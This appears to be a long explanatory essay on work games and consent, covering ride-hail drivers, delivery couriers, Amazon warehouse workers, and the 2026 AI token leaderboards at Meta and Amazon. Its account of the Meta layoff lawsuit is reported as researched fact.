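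One of the rule-benders, a driver in a college town, told Cameron that on the day before Thanksgiving he parked outside the dormitories and kept pressing "decline" because the airport trips paid too little. He eventually got $160 for a ride that usually paid $40, she recounts in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Algorithmic Management Is Changing Gig Work*. He may well have helped to raise the price, but students were leaving for the holiday all over town, so it could have gone up without him. He could feel that his tactic had worked even though he had no way to find out whether it had.

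If obeying the app and defying it both count as consent, Cameron's theory, like Burawoy's, needs some other behaviour that would count against it. Leaving is the obvious candidate. Cameron accepts that consent is more fragile here than earlier theorists supposed, partly because drivers are contractors. Cameron and colleagues cite research from 2018 to 2021 in which the typical Uber driver stayed for less than six months, which is a short time if the work is supposed to have won drivers' consent.

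Such high turnover also affects who gets interviewed. Suppose ten people start driving every month, and nine of them quit after a month while the tenth stays for a year. At any time, nine short-stayers and twelve long-stayers will be driving. A researcher who interviews drivers at random will therefore meet mostly long-stayers, even though nine in ten recruits quit after a month. Interviews are a good way to learn why some drivers like the job, but they can easily lead researchers to overestimate how many do.

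The choices also cover much less than they seem to. Cameron once sat logged in near Dupont Circle in Washington for three hours in the rain and received no requests, while passengers got into other cars around her. Support staff told her by text that she was eligible for rides. The next day the company apologised for a fault in the system. She could have moved the car or switched off the app, but she had no way to get the fault fixed or recover the evening's pay.

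Cameron calls this kind of work a "good bad job", one that people find attractive and meaningful in ways that mask its structural problems. She didn't love driving, but many of her interviewees did, and some said they earned more than they had at Walmart or a petrol station. Minotakis takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that AI at work has intensified surveillance and made decisions more opaque rather than bringing back the kind of consent Burawoy saw. They can both be right about the same driving shift, because a driver may enjoy choosing between two routes while the phone records speed and braking on either one.

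### The worker as a small business

Platforms call someone who makes all these decisions alone a boss. Cameron and colleagues reproduce a Lyft advertisement with the line "Maybe the best boss you've ever had is you", and Uber's version is "Earn like a boss". The researchers call the gap between this promise and the working day the "platform paradox". In their view, platforms sustain it through *neo-normative control*, which steers people by appealing to their independence and individuality. An older example is a call centre that lets staff wear what they like and throws parties, while the calls stay as unpleasant as before.

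Drivers are like business owners in that they provide the car, pay for the petrol and decide when to work. But a plumber who gets better at the job can take that skill, and often the customers, anywhere. Drivers build elaborate spreadsheets of surge prices, but Cameron and colleagues point out that what they learn is often useless outside the app. Online freelancers have more say over their work but may find it hard to stop working. One told researchers that she had to be available "around the clock" because the algorithm moved her down the list if she replied more slowly.

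Purcell and Brook ask why so many people choose this work. They reinterpreted other researchers' studies, mainly of Uber drivers in North America, and did no fieldwork of their own. They thought Burawoy's "hegemonic despotism" was too one-sided because it explains why frightened workers submit but not why any are keen, so they turned to two other thinkers.

Antonio Gramsci used "common sense" to mean beliefs that people absorb from the society around them and seldom examine, many of which suit those in power. He used "good sense" to mean what people work out from their own experience. He thought that most people hold some of each, even where the two conflict, and that the conflict can leave them unable to act. A driver might sincerely tell a cousin that it's great to have no boss, and later that day complain just as sincerely in a group chat that the app punishes anyone who refuses a trip.

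The studies that Purcell and Brook collected contain many such mixtures. Some North American drivers blamed their low earnings on their own failure to seize opportunities. Brazilian drivers valued having no boss, but they were comparing Uber with earlier jobs that had poor pay, rigid hours and a manager watching them. After an unusually low rating, a Lyft driver named Mason bought water and sweets for passengers. A café owner might do much the same after a bad review, but Purcell and Brook see Mason's response as an extension of the algorithm, because she was serving the rating rather than using her own creative capacity.

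It's hard to say who should sort beliefs into the two kinds. The Brazilian drivers had learned to dislike managers from working under them, which sounds like good sense. Purcell and Brook accept that the wish to escape a manager is deeply felt, and argue that platforms exploit it. *Algorithmic Management in Food Delivery Platforms* (2022) similarly argues that courier apps combine old-fashioned discipline with an appeal to workers' demand for autonomy. But Purcell and Brook also hold that feeling in control does not make a driver's relationship with the platform less exploitative. They may be right about the relationship, but their view means that drivers' contentment could not count as evidence against them, however many drivers were contented.

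Their other source is the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who studied how people come to govern themselves. In lectures in 1978–79, he described the ideal of people as "entrepreneurs of themselves", who treat their own abilities as an asset to invest in and draw an income from. A courier who thinks like a small business and makes only £30 on a wet Tuesday will wonder whether to buy a faster bike, wait nearer the restaurants or start an hour earlier, whereas an employee might blame the rota. The next Tuesday, the courier may be out working by five without anyone having asked.

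Purcell and Brook want to use both Gramsci's idea that workers hold conflicting views and Foucault's idea that workers manage themselves. They think Foucault's idea alone makes people seem too isolated to resist together.

Galière used Foucault's ideas in a 2020 study of why food couriers consent to algorithmic management. In a later article for managers, she calls such management a subtle way to make supposedly independent people work alike. But she also stresses that workers don't take up these tools passively, but interpret them through their own views and resources and sometimes work around them. She even recommends quests, arguing that they can teach workers how the software responds to what they do.

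A worker's reasons can be very different from the company's. Gaillard and Galière (2024), in *Resistance to economic exploitation or religious oppression?*, studied Muslim migrants who delivered food in France. The platforms were indifferent to their religion, and the couriers felt able to reconcile their faith with their work. They put this freedom ahead of money and accepted exploitative conditions to get it. Their preference seems to have come largely from how other employers treated Muslims, and can be explained without any advertising about being your own boss.

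### A part-timer who knows the terms

The hardest case for the theory is someone with another income who likes choosing their hours and knows what the work pays. *Gig-dependent or just gigging?*, a study of 35 couriers in an English city, includes a student who comes close to this description. The student made about £12 an hour and found £120 for ten hours a week "very satisfactory". Another courier, who had a full-time job with paid holidays, called deliveries "perfect" for earning a bit extra before the end of the month.

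The study interprets some couriers' talk of autonomy as "functional self-deception", a way to keep feeling in control when they mostly aren't. This may fit the full-time courier who liked being able to stop at any time but admitted, "honestly, I almost never stop". It doesn't fit the student, who really could stop.

In Burawoy's sense, consent is manufactured when doing the work produces the commitment. On this evidence, the student had a preference beforehand, compared the options and satisfied it, so calling the result manufactured consent would add nothing. This is awkward for labour process theory, because the student helps to keep the platform running even though nobody had to win them over.

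Knowing the terms is a hard condition to meet, though. In *Gaining transparency in Uber's algorithmic management*, Pidoux, Kypraiou and Dehaye used the personal data of 12 Paris drivers to make what they call the first estimate of Uber drivers' working time in the city. If researchers needed the drivers' data files to work out how long the drivers worked, many drivers probably don't know their true hourly pay.

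The English couriers' reaction to a scheduling change also gives a rough idea of how much they valued choosing their hours. One platform had made them book shifts, with first pick for those who delivered fastest, accepted the most orders and completed their shifts. It then let everyone log on whenever they liked. Couriers had more choice, but both casual and full-time ones complained that their earnings suffered. A casual courier who had averaged £9.80 an hour said that on a nice day "everyone will be out", and you could go an hour without an order. Even people with another income seem willing to give up only a limited amount of money for flexibility.

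A preference for flexible hours explains why someone logs on, but not why a driver who meant to stop at nine is still out at half past ten. A platform could test whether the small choices keep drivers working by giving a random half of its part-time drivers an automatic mode that accepts trips for them. Their average pay would stay the same, and they could still log off whenever they liked. Before each shift, drivers in both groups would say when they planned to finish.

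If both groups finished roughly when they had planned, the small choices would not be what kept drivers at work, but they would be if the drivers who made their own choices regularly ran an hour over and the others only ten minutes. Even then, some might have stayed because they enjoyed making decisions. The researchers could let everyone try both modes, show them what they had earned per hour in each, and ask which they wanted to keep. Drivers who chose to keep making their own decisions and didn't regret the late nights could reasonably be said to be satisfying a preference, unlike those who wished they had gone home at nine.

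## Games that workers make for themselves

Some drivers turn these small choices into a game with a goal they set themselves, independently of any company scheme. A driver might try to make every passenger laugh, or to keep the car moving for fifty minutes of each hour, and never mention it to anyone.

In a work game, unlike in gamification, workers decide at least part of what counts as winning, using whatever the job supplies. The machinists at Allied took the piece rate as given, but they set their own 140% ceiling and taught each other how to make out. Cameron, in *“Making Out” While Driving* (2022), notes that Burawoy gave a ham to the experienced worker who had helped him improve.

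Burawoy wrote about work games to explain cooperation that nobody had ordered. Staff may join a sales contest because the manager who announced it is watching, but a machinist who plans his shift around making out has to supply the thought and effort himself. Minotakis explains that, in Burawoy's account, such choices lead workers to see themselves as active subjects with some independence from management. Mollick and Rothbard's basketball contest therefore tested something else, and the Indian trouser workers who tried to beat their own counters came closer to what Burawoy had in mind.

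A work game also needs some uncertainty. Cameron cites the sociologist Rachel Sherman's 2007 study of luxury hotels, in which staff put on a performance for guests who might tip well. If they were sure a guest never tipped, they made no extra effort and left him to carry his own bags.

### Two games in the same car

Cameron drove for 160 hours in a large East Coast city between 2016 and 2019 and took notes on 112 rides as a passenger. She also conducted 136 interviews with 63 people from 23 North American cities, speaking to many of them more than once. She calls the company "RideHail", because Uber and Lyft worked in much the same way and many drivers used both.

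Earlier researchers had found that workers learned a game from colleagues and competed with them at it. Cameron found two games among these drivers, even though most of them had no colleagues to learn from. When she asked one driver whether he ever saw others, he said he saw them as icons in the passenger app.

| | Relational game | Efficiency game |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A good encounter with each passenger | The most money in the least time |
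| Typical moves | Water, phone chargers, music, a sympathetic ear | Little small talk, no stops for food, a bag on the front seat |
| Where drivers keep score | Ratings and compliments in the app | Their own spreadsheets and ledgers |
| How they know they have won | A high rating | They can't be sure |
| How they see the company | As a partner | As an opponent |

In the relational game, drivers did much more than the company asked. One gave water and a summer sausage to two football fans stuck in traffic, and joked that they would talk about him for the rest of their lives. Another decorated his car with fairy lights and tinsel for Friday nights among the student houses. Every driver Cameron interviewed knew their rating to two decimal places, and one spent two months trying to raise his from 4.8 to 4.9 for fun. Drivers who played this game did not report earning more in tips than other drivers.

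Fear could explain some of this, because RideHail could deactivate drivers with low ratings and did not tell them the exact minimum. Suppose the minimum is 4.6 and the rating is the average of the last 100 scores. A driver at 4.8 would fall below the minimum if six one-star scores replaced five-star ones, and a driver at 4.9 would fall below it after eight. The extra protection seems small for two months of effort.

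The relational game ties drivers to the platform through the score. Drivers who trusted the app to recognise good service also tended to trust its suggestions, including where to go and which trips to take. One driver accepted 98% or 99% of rides. Another could not explain how the app chose trips but was content to credit "God and the algorithm".

Efficiency players wanted passengers in and out of the car quickly. One driver refused to stop at McDonald's because waiting paid 17 cents a minute, or about $10 an hour, and the car would smell of fries. RideHail's figures left out petrol, waiting time and wear on the car, so these drivers kept their own accounts. One spent more than half of his nearly six hours of interviews talking about them. Even he could not find out whether the app had given another driver a better trip.

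Trying to win kept these drivers working hard during a shift, but it gave them little loyalty to RideHail. Many talked wistfully about quitting. Cameron concludes that winning the efficiency game did not overlap with the company's goals, which seems too strong. A driver who drops off one passenger quickly is free sooner for the next, which benefits the company. Their interests conflict when the driver turns down a low-fare trip or tries to manipulate the app.

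The efficiency players also cast doubt on Burawoy's claim that nobody can play a game and question its rules at the same time. They complained at length that the app misled them about surges and underpaid them, and one compared RideHail to a pimp, yet they kept trying to beat it. Their distrust of the rules seems to have been part of how they played.

It is less clear that the two games belong to two kinds of driver. Cameron writes that most people mainly played one, but quotes some drivers as examples of both. The woman whose unicorn decorations delighted her passengers also mocked the company's badges and asked for cash instead. Another driver said that compliments made her want to do better, but also that she just wanted to get people to their destination, take her money and have them out of her car. These drivers may have switched between games as their mood changed during a long shift.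 Cameron found no link between which game drivers played and their work history or how much they depended on the money.

This makes it hard to tell whether the relational game keeps people on the platform longer, which Cameron suggests only as a possibility. Her interviews do show that a game can end quickly. One interviewee had called himself a partner of RideHail until the company suspended him over a customer's complaint that Cameron considers dubious. RideHail reinstated him, but he told her he "had finally realized what type of situation he was in". He no longer talked about either game and soon left.

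### Grinding and playing against the app

Uber redesigned its drivers' app in 2018, after years of complaints, and made it look more like a video game. Vasudevan and Chan (2022), in *Gamification and work games*, studied how drivers responded. They read 157 threads from 2018 to 2020, each with at least 50 comments, on UberPeople.net, a large drivers' forum. They also examined 44 screenshots and 16 tutorial videos that drivers had made. Neither researcher had driven for Uber. They reworded the posts they quote so that nobody could trace the drivers.

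"Grinding" is a gamers' word for repeating a dull task to earn an eventual reward. One driver spent nearly a week on a single quest. Another described losing track of time until the work was over. A third, who had begun to accept quests and shared rides that weren't worth the effort, compared the job to an addiction. This driver had noticed the game's influence and disliked it, contrary to what Burawoy's work would suggest.

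Other drivers used the app in ways that Uber had not intended, which Vasudevan and Chan call "oppositional play". They describe three such games:

- *Mario Karting* takes its name from a racing video game in which players pick up useful items along the way. Uber had begun to replace its surge multiplier with a fixed sum added to a trip. Drivers would enter a surge area, secure the extra sum and then leave to use it on an ordinary trip in a neighbouring town.
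- *Longhauling* means taking a longer route than the one the app suggests after the passenger has agreed to a fixed price.
- *Shuffling* means avoiding a passenger until the waiting time runs out, then collecting a $5 no-show fee.

The games differ in who bears the loss. Suppose a passenger has agreed to pay $30 and the driver earns $1.20 a mile. On the app's 15-mile route, the driver gets $18 and Uber keeps $12. If the driver longhauls by taking an 18-mile route instead, the driver gets $21.60 and Uber keeps $8.40. Some drivers posted screenshots in which they had proudly circled a negative amount for Uber. They argued that the passenger lost nothing, since the price was fixed and they looked for routes that took no longer. But one driver always first asked passengers how long they had lived in the city and longhauled the newcomers, which suggests that locals might have objected.

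In shuffling, the passenger pays. Drivers on the forum argued fiercely about the practice. Some thought it unfair to honest drivers and feared Uber would discipline everyone, while others said it made up for Uber's unfair pay.

Drivers also used the forum to run small experiments, compare earnings and work out whether Uber Pro was worth the trouble. More than three-quarters of those who voted in one thread thought the programme was worthless, though people who join such a thread are unlikely to be typical. Vasudevan and Chan call these activities the "sensemaking game", but this use of "game" is too broad, because it would also cover much of the work of a union's research department, which compares pay within a trade.

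Vasudevan and Chan conclude that even drivers who play against the app consent to Uber's rules, because Uber sets the conditions and can deactivate anyone who goes too far. But drivers who obey the rules for fear of losing their accounts are being coerced, even if they enjoy the game. Vasudevan and Chan also suggest that leaving may be the only way to opt out. By that standard, drivers who can't afford to leave could never show that they don't consent.

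### Bicycle couriers in Budapest

In *Consent and Resistance*, Ürmössy (2024) looked at both kinds of game on one platform, Foodpanda (Foodora since 2023). For her fieldwork, from September 2021 to March 2022, she worked for 25 hours as a bicycle courier in Budapest and interviewed seven couriers.

The games "from above" included a ranking that sorted couriers into ten groups and let those in higher groups choose their shifts earlier. On certain days, a bonus called *Pandapróba* ("Panda challenge") paid 2,400 forints (about €6) for ten deliveries and 50,000 (about €130) for fifty, which took 12 to 16 hours. The bonus per delivery thus rose from 240 forints to 1,000. The games "from below" included races and bets, for cash or trays of beer, on who could deliver the most orders.

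Workers' own games can merge with the company's. A courier whom Ürmössy calls Archibald worked for 14 hours on a bonus day, "not because I'm a greedy idiot", he said, but to outdo a friend. The friend had once made 49 deliveries in a day, and Archibald had told him he would make 52. Foodpanda had set the bonus, but the two friends turned it into a contest. The top bonus came at 50 deliveries, so it gave Archibald no reason to aim for the last two.

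Ürmössy distinguishes games that stay within the company's limits, which she calls "making do", from games that go against its interests, which she calls "making out". The machinists used "making out" in nearly the opposite sense, for games that usually suited management. She classes most of the couriers' own games as harmless to Foodpanda, and only one game that went against its interests was common. Couriers had to accept or decline an order seeing only a code for the restaurant, so they memorised the codes and declined orders likely to involve a long ride. A few "laid-back" couriers also made up excuses to drop an order or end a shift early, which could annoy their colleagues.

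When Ürmössy asked the couriers what they would change, many wanted a maximum delivery distance. Only one wanted an algorithm that was easier to understand and less addictive, and nobody mentioned the ranking or the constant monitoring. She takes this as evidence that the games help to produce consent, but she names other causes too. One courier said the alternative was shift work in a factory, and Archibald said that health care paid less than a quarter as much. The season probably mattered as well, because in winter there were enough shifts for everyone, so these couriers could ignore a ranking that might have worried them in summer.

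Some couriers may also have seen hard riding as a game before they took the job. Nagy (2024), in *Body and Mind*, found that cycling couriers in Hungary tended to justify insecure working conditions by treating the job as a sport. Burawoy's account doesn't fit a keen cyclist who already likes to ride hard in bad weather very well, because Foodpanda did not have to create that enthusiasm.

Couriers may have less room for such games now. Szabó (2025) describes a new arrangement at Wolt, another delivery platform in Budapest, which relies on migrant couriers and leaves their management to fleet companies that control them more tightly.

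### Tricks in Amazon's warehouses

Amazon's warehouse staff can't choose their shifts from day to day or decline a dull task, but they play games too. Cheon and Erickson studied them in a two-year ethnography that began in September 2020. They followed three online communities of Amazon workers, for at least twenty hours a week in the busiest periods, and interviewed 16 people from 16 warehouses in 12 American states. They did their research outside the warehouses because they thought a partnership with Amazon would restrict what they could report. Many workers declined to take part, often because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or suspected the research was really for Amazon.

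The workers spoke of "tricks", which Cheon and Erickson interpret as work games in Burawoy's sense, as distinct from the games that Amazon itself put on screens. They divide the tricks into three categories:

- *Active consenting resistance* means accepting the rules while turning the tracking system's weaknesses to one's own advantage, for instance by arranging tasks so that the recorded pace looks better. Most of the tricks were of this kind.
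- *Passive consenting resistance* means breaking a rule without being noticed, such as sitting down for a short rest where Amazon does not allow it.
- *Non-consenting resistance* means refusing to play and finding ways not to work under the system at all, such as hiding during a shift.

These categories usefully separate workers who want a good score from those who want to avoid being scored, but the boundaries are blurry. A worker who rests out of sight and one who hides for longer are both trying not to be noticed. Cheon and Erickson also count getting to the toilet and back before the system records any inactivity as winning a small game, though most people would see it as meeting a basic need.

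The meaning of consent is a larger problem. Cheon and Erickson argue that workers consent to the games because they can choose whether to use the tricks. But Amazon can discipline or dismiss people who work too slowly. Workers said it expected pickers to handle more than 200 items an hour at first and 420 in peak season. By contrast, a machinist at Allied who gave up on a bad job still received base pay. Using a trick to avoid a warning shows that a picker wants to keep the job, but it is little evidence of consent in Burawoy's sense.

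The tricks also differ from making out in their effect on output. The machinists' game produced more engine parts. Some of the warehouse tricks probably raised real output too, by saving unnecessary walking, but others only improved the figures. Cheon and Erickson consider the tricks largely in line with management's interest in high productivity, which is true of those that saved walking but doubtful for those that only improved the figures. One interviewee said that managers also sometimes moved hours around in the system to make their own results look better.

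Cheon and Erickson found little collective action. Workers traded advice online but rarely in person, because they stood at separate stations and had little time to talk. In person, they did little more together than briefly cover for a friend, and only a few did that. Cheon and Erickson suggest that individual scores keep people focused on their own performance, and that Amazon's close watch on union organising discourages larger collective efforts. Sixteen interviews can't show how common collective action is across the company, though, and their paper cites research on strikes at Amazon's German warehouses.

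### Telling consent from resistance

A picker who takes a quicker route than the one the device suggests is disobeying it, but may also handle more items and enjoy a dull afternoon a bit more. A writer could cite the extra items as evidence of consent or the disobedience as evidence of resistance. Cheon and Erickson quote the organisational researcher David Collinson, who held that consent and resistance often contain elements of each other. That is surely true, but it doesn't help much without a way to tell how much of each is present.

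Three questions help in judging such an act without guessing at the worker's state of mind. The first is who gains from it, counting colleagues and customers as well as the company. The second is whether workers challenge the rule or only get round it, since someone can dodge a target for years without disputing that there should be one. The third is whether a private habit spreads and workers begin to make demands together, because the habit then means more.

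Warehouse workers who handle easy items first to improve their rate gain some safety from discipline. Amazon gains only if more goods get moved, and colleagues may lose because somebody still has to deal with the heavy boxes. The workers do all they can to meet the target, and the advice they share online is about reaching it rather than lowering it. By these tests, the practice is barely resistance. But it isn't clearly consent either, unless they would keep doing it if a low rate no longer put their jobs at risk.

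The effect of the Budapest couriers' restaurant codes depends on how many people know them. Suppose ten couriers share ten orders, two of which involve a long ride. If nobody knows the codes, each courier has a 20% chance of getting a long ride. If six know the codes and decline those orders, the other four each have a 50% chance. Foodpanda still gets everything delivered, but beginners do the long rides that the experts decline.

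But if all ten know the codes, nobody will take the long rides by mistake. Foodpanda would then have to pay more for them, limit the distance or punish refusals more severely. Without ever holding a meeting, the couriers would have put pressure on the company over what many of them told Ürmössy they wanted to change. She thinks sharing the codes more widely could help couriers resist together, but she found no sign that they had organised to do so.

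An open letter in the couriers' Facebook group called for a one-day boycott in November 2021. Archibald thought Foodpanda could get people back on their bikes with an extra 100 forints (about 25 cents) an hour.

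## Ranking office workers by how much AI they use

In 2026, staff at several technology companies competed over how much AI they used. Their employers had to pay for that use, whereas Foodpanda could charge for the deliveries its Budapest couriers competed over.

### What a token count measures

The AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants process text in small units called tokens. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that a token is about four characters and that a prompt of one or two sentences is about 30 tokens. AI companies usually charge business customers by the token, so an employer can count each employee's tokens at almost no cost.

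A high count may mean that someone has found good uses for AI, especially for agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that process tokens, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens.

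Employers also wanted to justify what they had already spent. Amazon expected to invest $200 billion in 2026, mostly in AI and data centres, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*. A more sympathetic reason comes from Gil Luria, a technology analyst quoted in Roytburg's *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (2026), who thinks AI tools could make everyone more productive but that most people won't change how they work without an incentive.

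### Claudeonomics at Meta

An employee of Meta, which owns Facebook, used company data to build a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's model Claude. It covered more than 85,000 employees and listed the 250 who used the most tokens, with titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". The Information revealed the leaderboard on 6 April 2026 and reported that total usage had passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days.

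That comes to about 700 million tokens per employee, or 24 million a day. An employee would have to type nearly 800,000 short prompts a day, at 30 tokens each, to use that many, so most of the tokens must have come from text that software fed to the models or that the models produced.

The average is also a poor guide to how much a typical employee used. The top user used 281 billion tokens, about 400 times the average. If the top 250 averaged 60 billion each, they would account for a quarter of the total.

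Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, estimated the cost at $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, but thought Meta had probably negotiated a discount and might have paid something over $100 million. That is roughly $1,200 to $10,600 per employee for 30 days. Engineers at Meta told Gergely that many colleagues were running agents that used huge numbers of tokens for little or no result, and that people at the top of the leaderboard produced throwaway work. One long-serving engineer suspected that Meta wanted the extra activity as training data for its next coding model. This was a guess, and it seems unlikely if much of the activity was junk.

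The leaderboard closed on 8 April. A notice on the page described it as a bit of fun and said it had closed because its data had been shared outside the company. Meta told Munis that the employee had taken it down "at their discretion" and that the company had not asked for this. Gergely writes that Meta abolished it after a backlash on social media, and Gizmodo's *Cast Adrift, Meta Employees Have No Idea Who the ‘Token Legend’ Is* says the company built the system and apparently removed it. Meta's account is more specific than the other two, neither of which gives evidence that the company ordered the removal. But the employee may have felt pressure to remove it without being told to, because the side project had just embarrassed the company.

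After Claudeonomics closed, Meta still had a separate, official dashboard of token use, aimed at software engineers. Its head of personnel had told staff the year before that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026, and in January Meta changed its performance reviews to offer the best performers bonuses of 200% or more. Impact is not the same as token use, but it is much harder to see, so an employee might reasonably have thought that a high token count would help in a review.

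### Amazon's assurance

Amazon had set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week, and in early 2026 it began tracking token use on internal leaderboards. In May, employees told the Financial Times that colleagues were giving unnecessary tasks to MeshClaw, an in-house tool for running AI agents, to raise their token use.

Amazon had told staff that it would not use token statistics in performance evaluations, but several employees didn't believe that managers would ignore the statistics. "Managers are looking at it," one said, adding that some people were "very competitive about it".

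One of the rankings, KiroRank, was named after Amazon's coding assistant, Kiro. Staff could earn badges that appeared beside their names in the company directory. 404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated* reports that one employee cheated after management said they weren't using AI enough. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026), which recounts 404 Media's interviews, says the employee was told this in a performance review. The remark doesn't prove that Amazon broke its promise, since a manager could form that impression without opening a dashboard, but an employee who hears it in a review has little reason to care how the manager formed it.

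The same employee then automated prompts that had nothing to do with the job, and called improving this system "the most fun I've had at work". The employee started playing the game out of fear and kept playing because it was enjoyable. Researchers can easily miss this combination if they ask only whether someone is having fun.

KiroRank closed on 29 May, according to the Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees*. The official announcement said the ranking had achieved its goal of making staff aware of AI. Employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost, and a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, partly confirmed this. According to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, which summarises a second Financial Times report, Treadwell wrote to staff that the ranking had begun with good intentions but had led people to inflate their usage at Amazon's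 expense, and he asked them not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI".

Amazon said that a group of employees had created KiroRank and that it was never "a formal or approved tool", according to Mediaweek's *Amazon scraps AI leaderboard after workers caught cheating* (2026). Amazon also denied requiring teams to use AI, which is hard to reconcile with the weekly target unless an unenforced target doesn't count as a requirement. Employees may well have built the ranking themselves, as at Meta, but it counted something that management was already urging them to increase. The fact that they built it is therefore weak evidence that they would have cared about tokens without that pressure.

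### How the measure stopped working

Roytburg uses Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, to explain Amazon's trouble: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

A software company wants useful changes to its products, but usefulness is harder to count than the AI tokens its employees use. While nobody is trying to raise the token count, it is a rough sign of adoption, because people who do more with AI probably use more tokens. Once the company ranks people by the count, though, they can raise it without doing anything useful, most easily by leaving an agent running. People with little real work to show may have the strongest reason to do this.

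In this invented example, three developers do the same useful work before and after a ranking starts.

| Developer | Useful changes per month | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 million | 110 million |
| B | 5 | 50 million | 120 million |
| C | 1 | 10 million | 400 million |

Sorting the developers by token count gives the right order before the ranking begins but the reverse order afterwards. The company also ends up paying for almost four times as many tokens to get the same 16 changes.

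Tokens are an especially bad measure to reward because they are an input. The Indian trouser workers who chased a higher score made more trousers, whereas ranking developers by tokens is more like ranking machinists by how much metal they use. Gergely compares it with the old practice of judging programmers by lines of code, which they could increase by writing worse code.

The example of Bosworth's best engineer doesn't support the idea. Even if that engineer is ten times as productive and spends heavily on tokens, a mediocre colleague who spends as much won't become ten times as productive.

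Workers inflated their numbers even when they didn't want to top the leaderboard. A fairly new engineer at Microsoft, which also had a token leaderboard, told Gergely they were trying not to look like someone who "uses too little AI". The engineer asked an AI model questions that the documentation answered, which was slower than reading it, and had the model build features only to throw them away.

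At Salesforce, a business software company, a program on developers' computers showed their AI spending against an expected minimum. In one week of spring 2026, that minimum was $170 for two coding tools. Developers could also look up any colleague's spending, and many worked out the average and aimed slightly above it.

The developers can't all spend more than the average. If the average is $200 and everyone aims for 5% more, it rises to $210, and after ten such rounds it is about $326. The machinists at Allied kept output below 140% so that management would not raise the standard for everyone. The Salesforce developers had no such ceiling and raised the standard without any decision by management. They may have cared less about raising it because spending an extra dollar on tokens takes a developer almost no effort, whereas making an extra engine part takes a machinist quite a lot.

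Looking at token use can still be sensible. In 2025 Shopify, which provides software for online shops, built the first token leaderboard Gergely knows of. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asked the heaviest users what they were doing, which would have made it embarrassing to run an agent without a real task. Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" so that people wouldn't compete to top it. If a company only wants people to try a new tool, counting tokens may work well for a few months, as long as the company stops rewarding high counts once people have tried it.

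### Limits on spending

By the summer, employers had begun to worry about the cost of AI. Uber used up its token budget for all of 2026 in the first four months, heise reports, and its president, Andrew Macdonald, said the company would have to start weighing the cost of tokens against "headcount". That could worry employees who had used more AI to look indispensable.

If someone's AI spending jumps within a day, Shopify can automatically block their access until they confirm that the spike was deliberate. This has caught agents running out of control and exposed faults in Shopify's own systems. Salesforce was still loosening its limits in April, when some of its engineering departments removed their monthly maximums to "remove any friction".

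Amazon replaced token counts with "normalised deployments", which measure how regularly developers use AI to produce meaningful code. This is closer to what the company wants, but developers could probably inflate it too, for example by splitting one change into five small releases. How long the measure stays useful will depend on how Amazon uses it.

### The lawsuit over Meta's layoffs

In May 2026, Meta notified nearly 8,000 employees, about a tenth of its workforce, that they would lose their jobs. On 13 July, 26 of them sued anonymously in federal court in California. All had taken medical, parental or family leave and had requested or received adjustments for a disability. The 26 employees allege that Meta decided whom to lay off using token dashboards, records of keystrokes and other activity, and rankings produced partly by algorithms, according to *26 Meta employees sue, alleging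 AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026). Reports of the suit do not identify Claudeonomics as one of these dashboards.

The plaintiffs argue that people on leave cannot build up such scores. Suppose two employees each use 600 million tokens a month while at work, but one is on leave for four months out of six. Over the six months, that employee uses 1.2 billion tokens and the other uses 3.6 billion, so the one who took leave looks only a third as active. Dividing each total by the months worked would remove the difference, but the plaintiffs say Meta made no allowance for leave.

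Meta denies all this. It told the Associated Press that such decisions "were and are made by people, not AI". *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) describes a sworn declaration in which Linh Doan, a Meta personnel director, listed the criteria as job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, function, specialised skills and the efficiency of reporting lines. Doan said no plaintiff was chosen because of leave or disability.

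The two accounts are partly compatible, because people could have made every decision while relying on performance ratings that partly reflected AI use. Wiessner reports for Reuters that the plaintiffs allege Meta's reviews did partly reflect it. Nobody outside Meta has been able to establish whether token counts affected anyone's rating.

On 17 July, Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs. He found "serious questions going to the merits" but no likelihood that the workers would win, and he held that back pay or damages could make up for most of their losses. He was less sure about four plaintiffs on work visas, who would have 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. He said the workers' main difficulty was that "they were not in the rooms where it happened" (quoted in Reuters, *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you*, 2026).

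In the latest reported development, on 24 August, Orrick said the plaintiffs were unlikely to get a longer-lasting order preserving their jobs and benefits. Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, reports that the evidence so far had not persuaded Orrick that they would probably succeed. He thought their claims were better suited to arbitration, a private process that their contracts require, where they can ask for an independent audit of the layoff decisions.

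### A voluntary game with a job at stake

Nobody at Meta had to try to become a Token Legend. But if a company might use the scores to choose whom to dismiss, employees can no longer opt out by ignoring the leaderboard, because they still have a score, and probably a low one.

A ranking can affect behaviour even if the company never uses the scores. Suppose a developer believes that a low count adds one percentage point to the chance of being laid off, and that a layoff would cost $100,000 in lost pay. The expected loss is $1,000, and running an agent overnight costs the developer nothing, so it makes sense to run one even if the company's assurances that it won't use the scores are 99% likely to be true. A high count therefore doesn't show whether someone likes AI, enjoys competing or is afraid of being laid off.

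An employer could make its assurance more believable by keeping the figures from managers. Before Amazon closed KiroRank, it had restricted its team-wide usage statistics so that employees could see only their own. This removed much of the rivalry between colleagues, but managers, whom employees feared, kept their access to the statistics.

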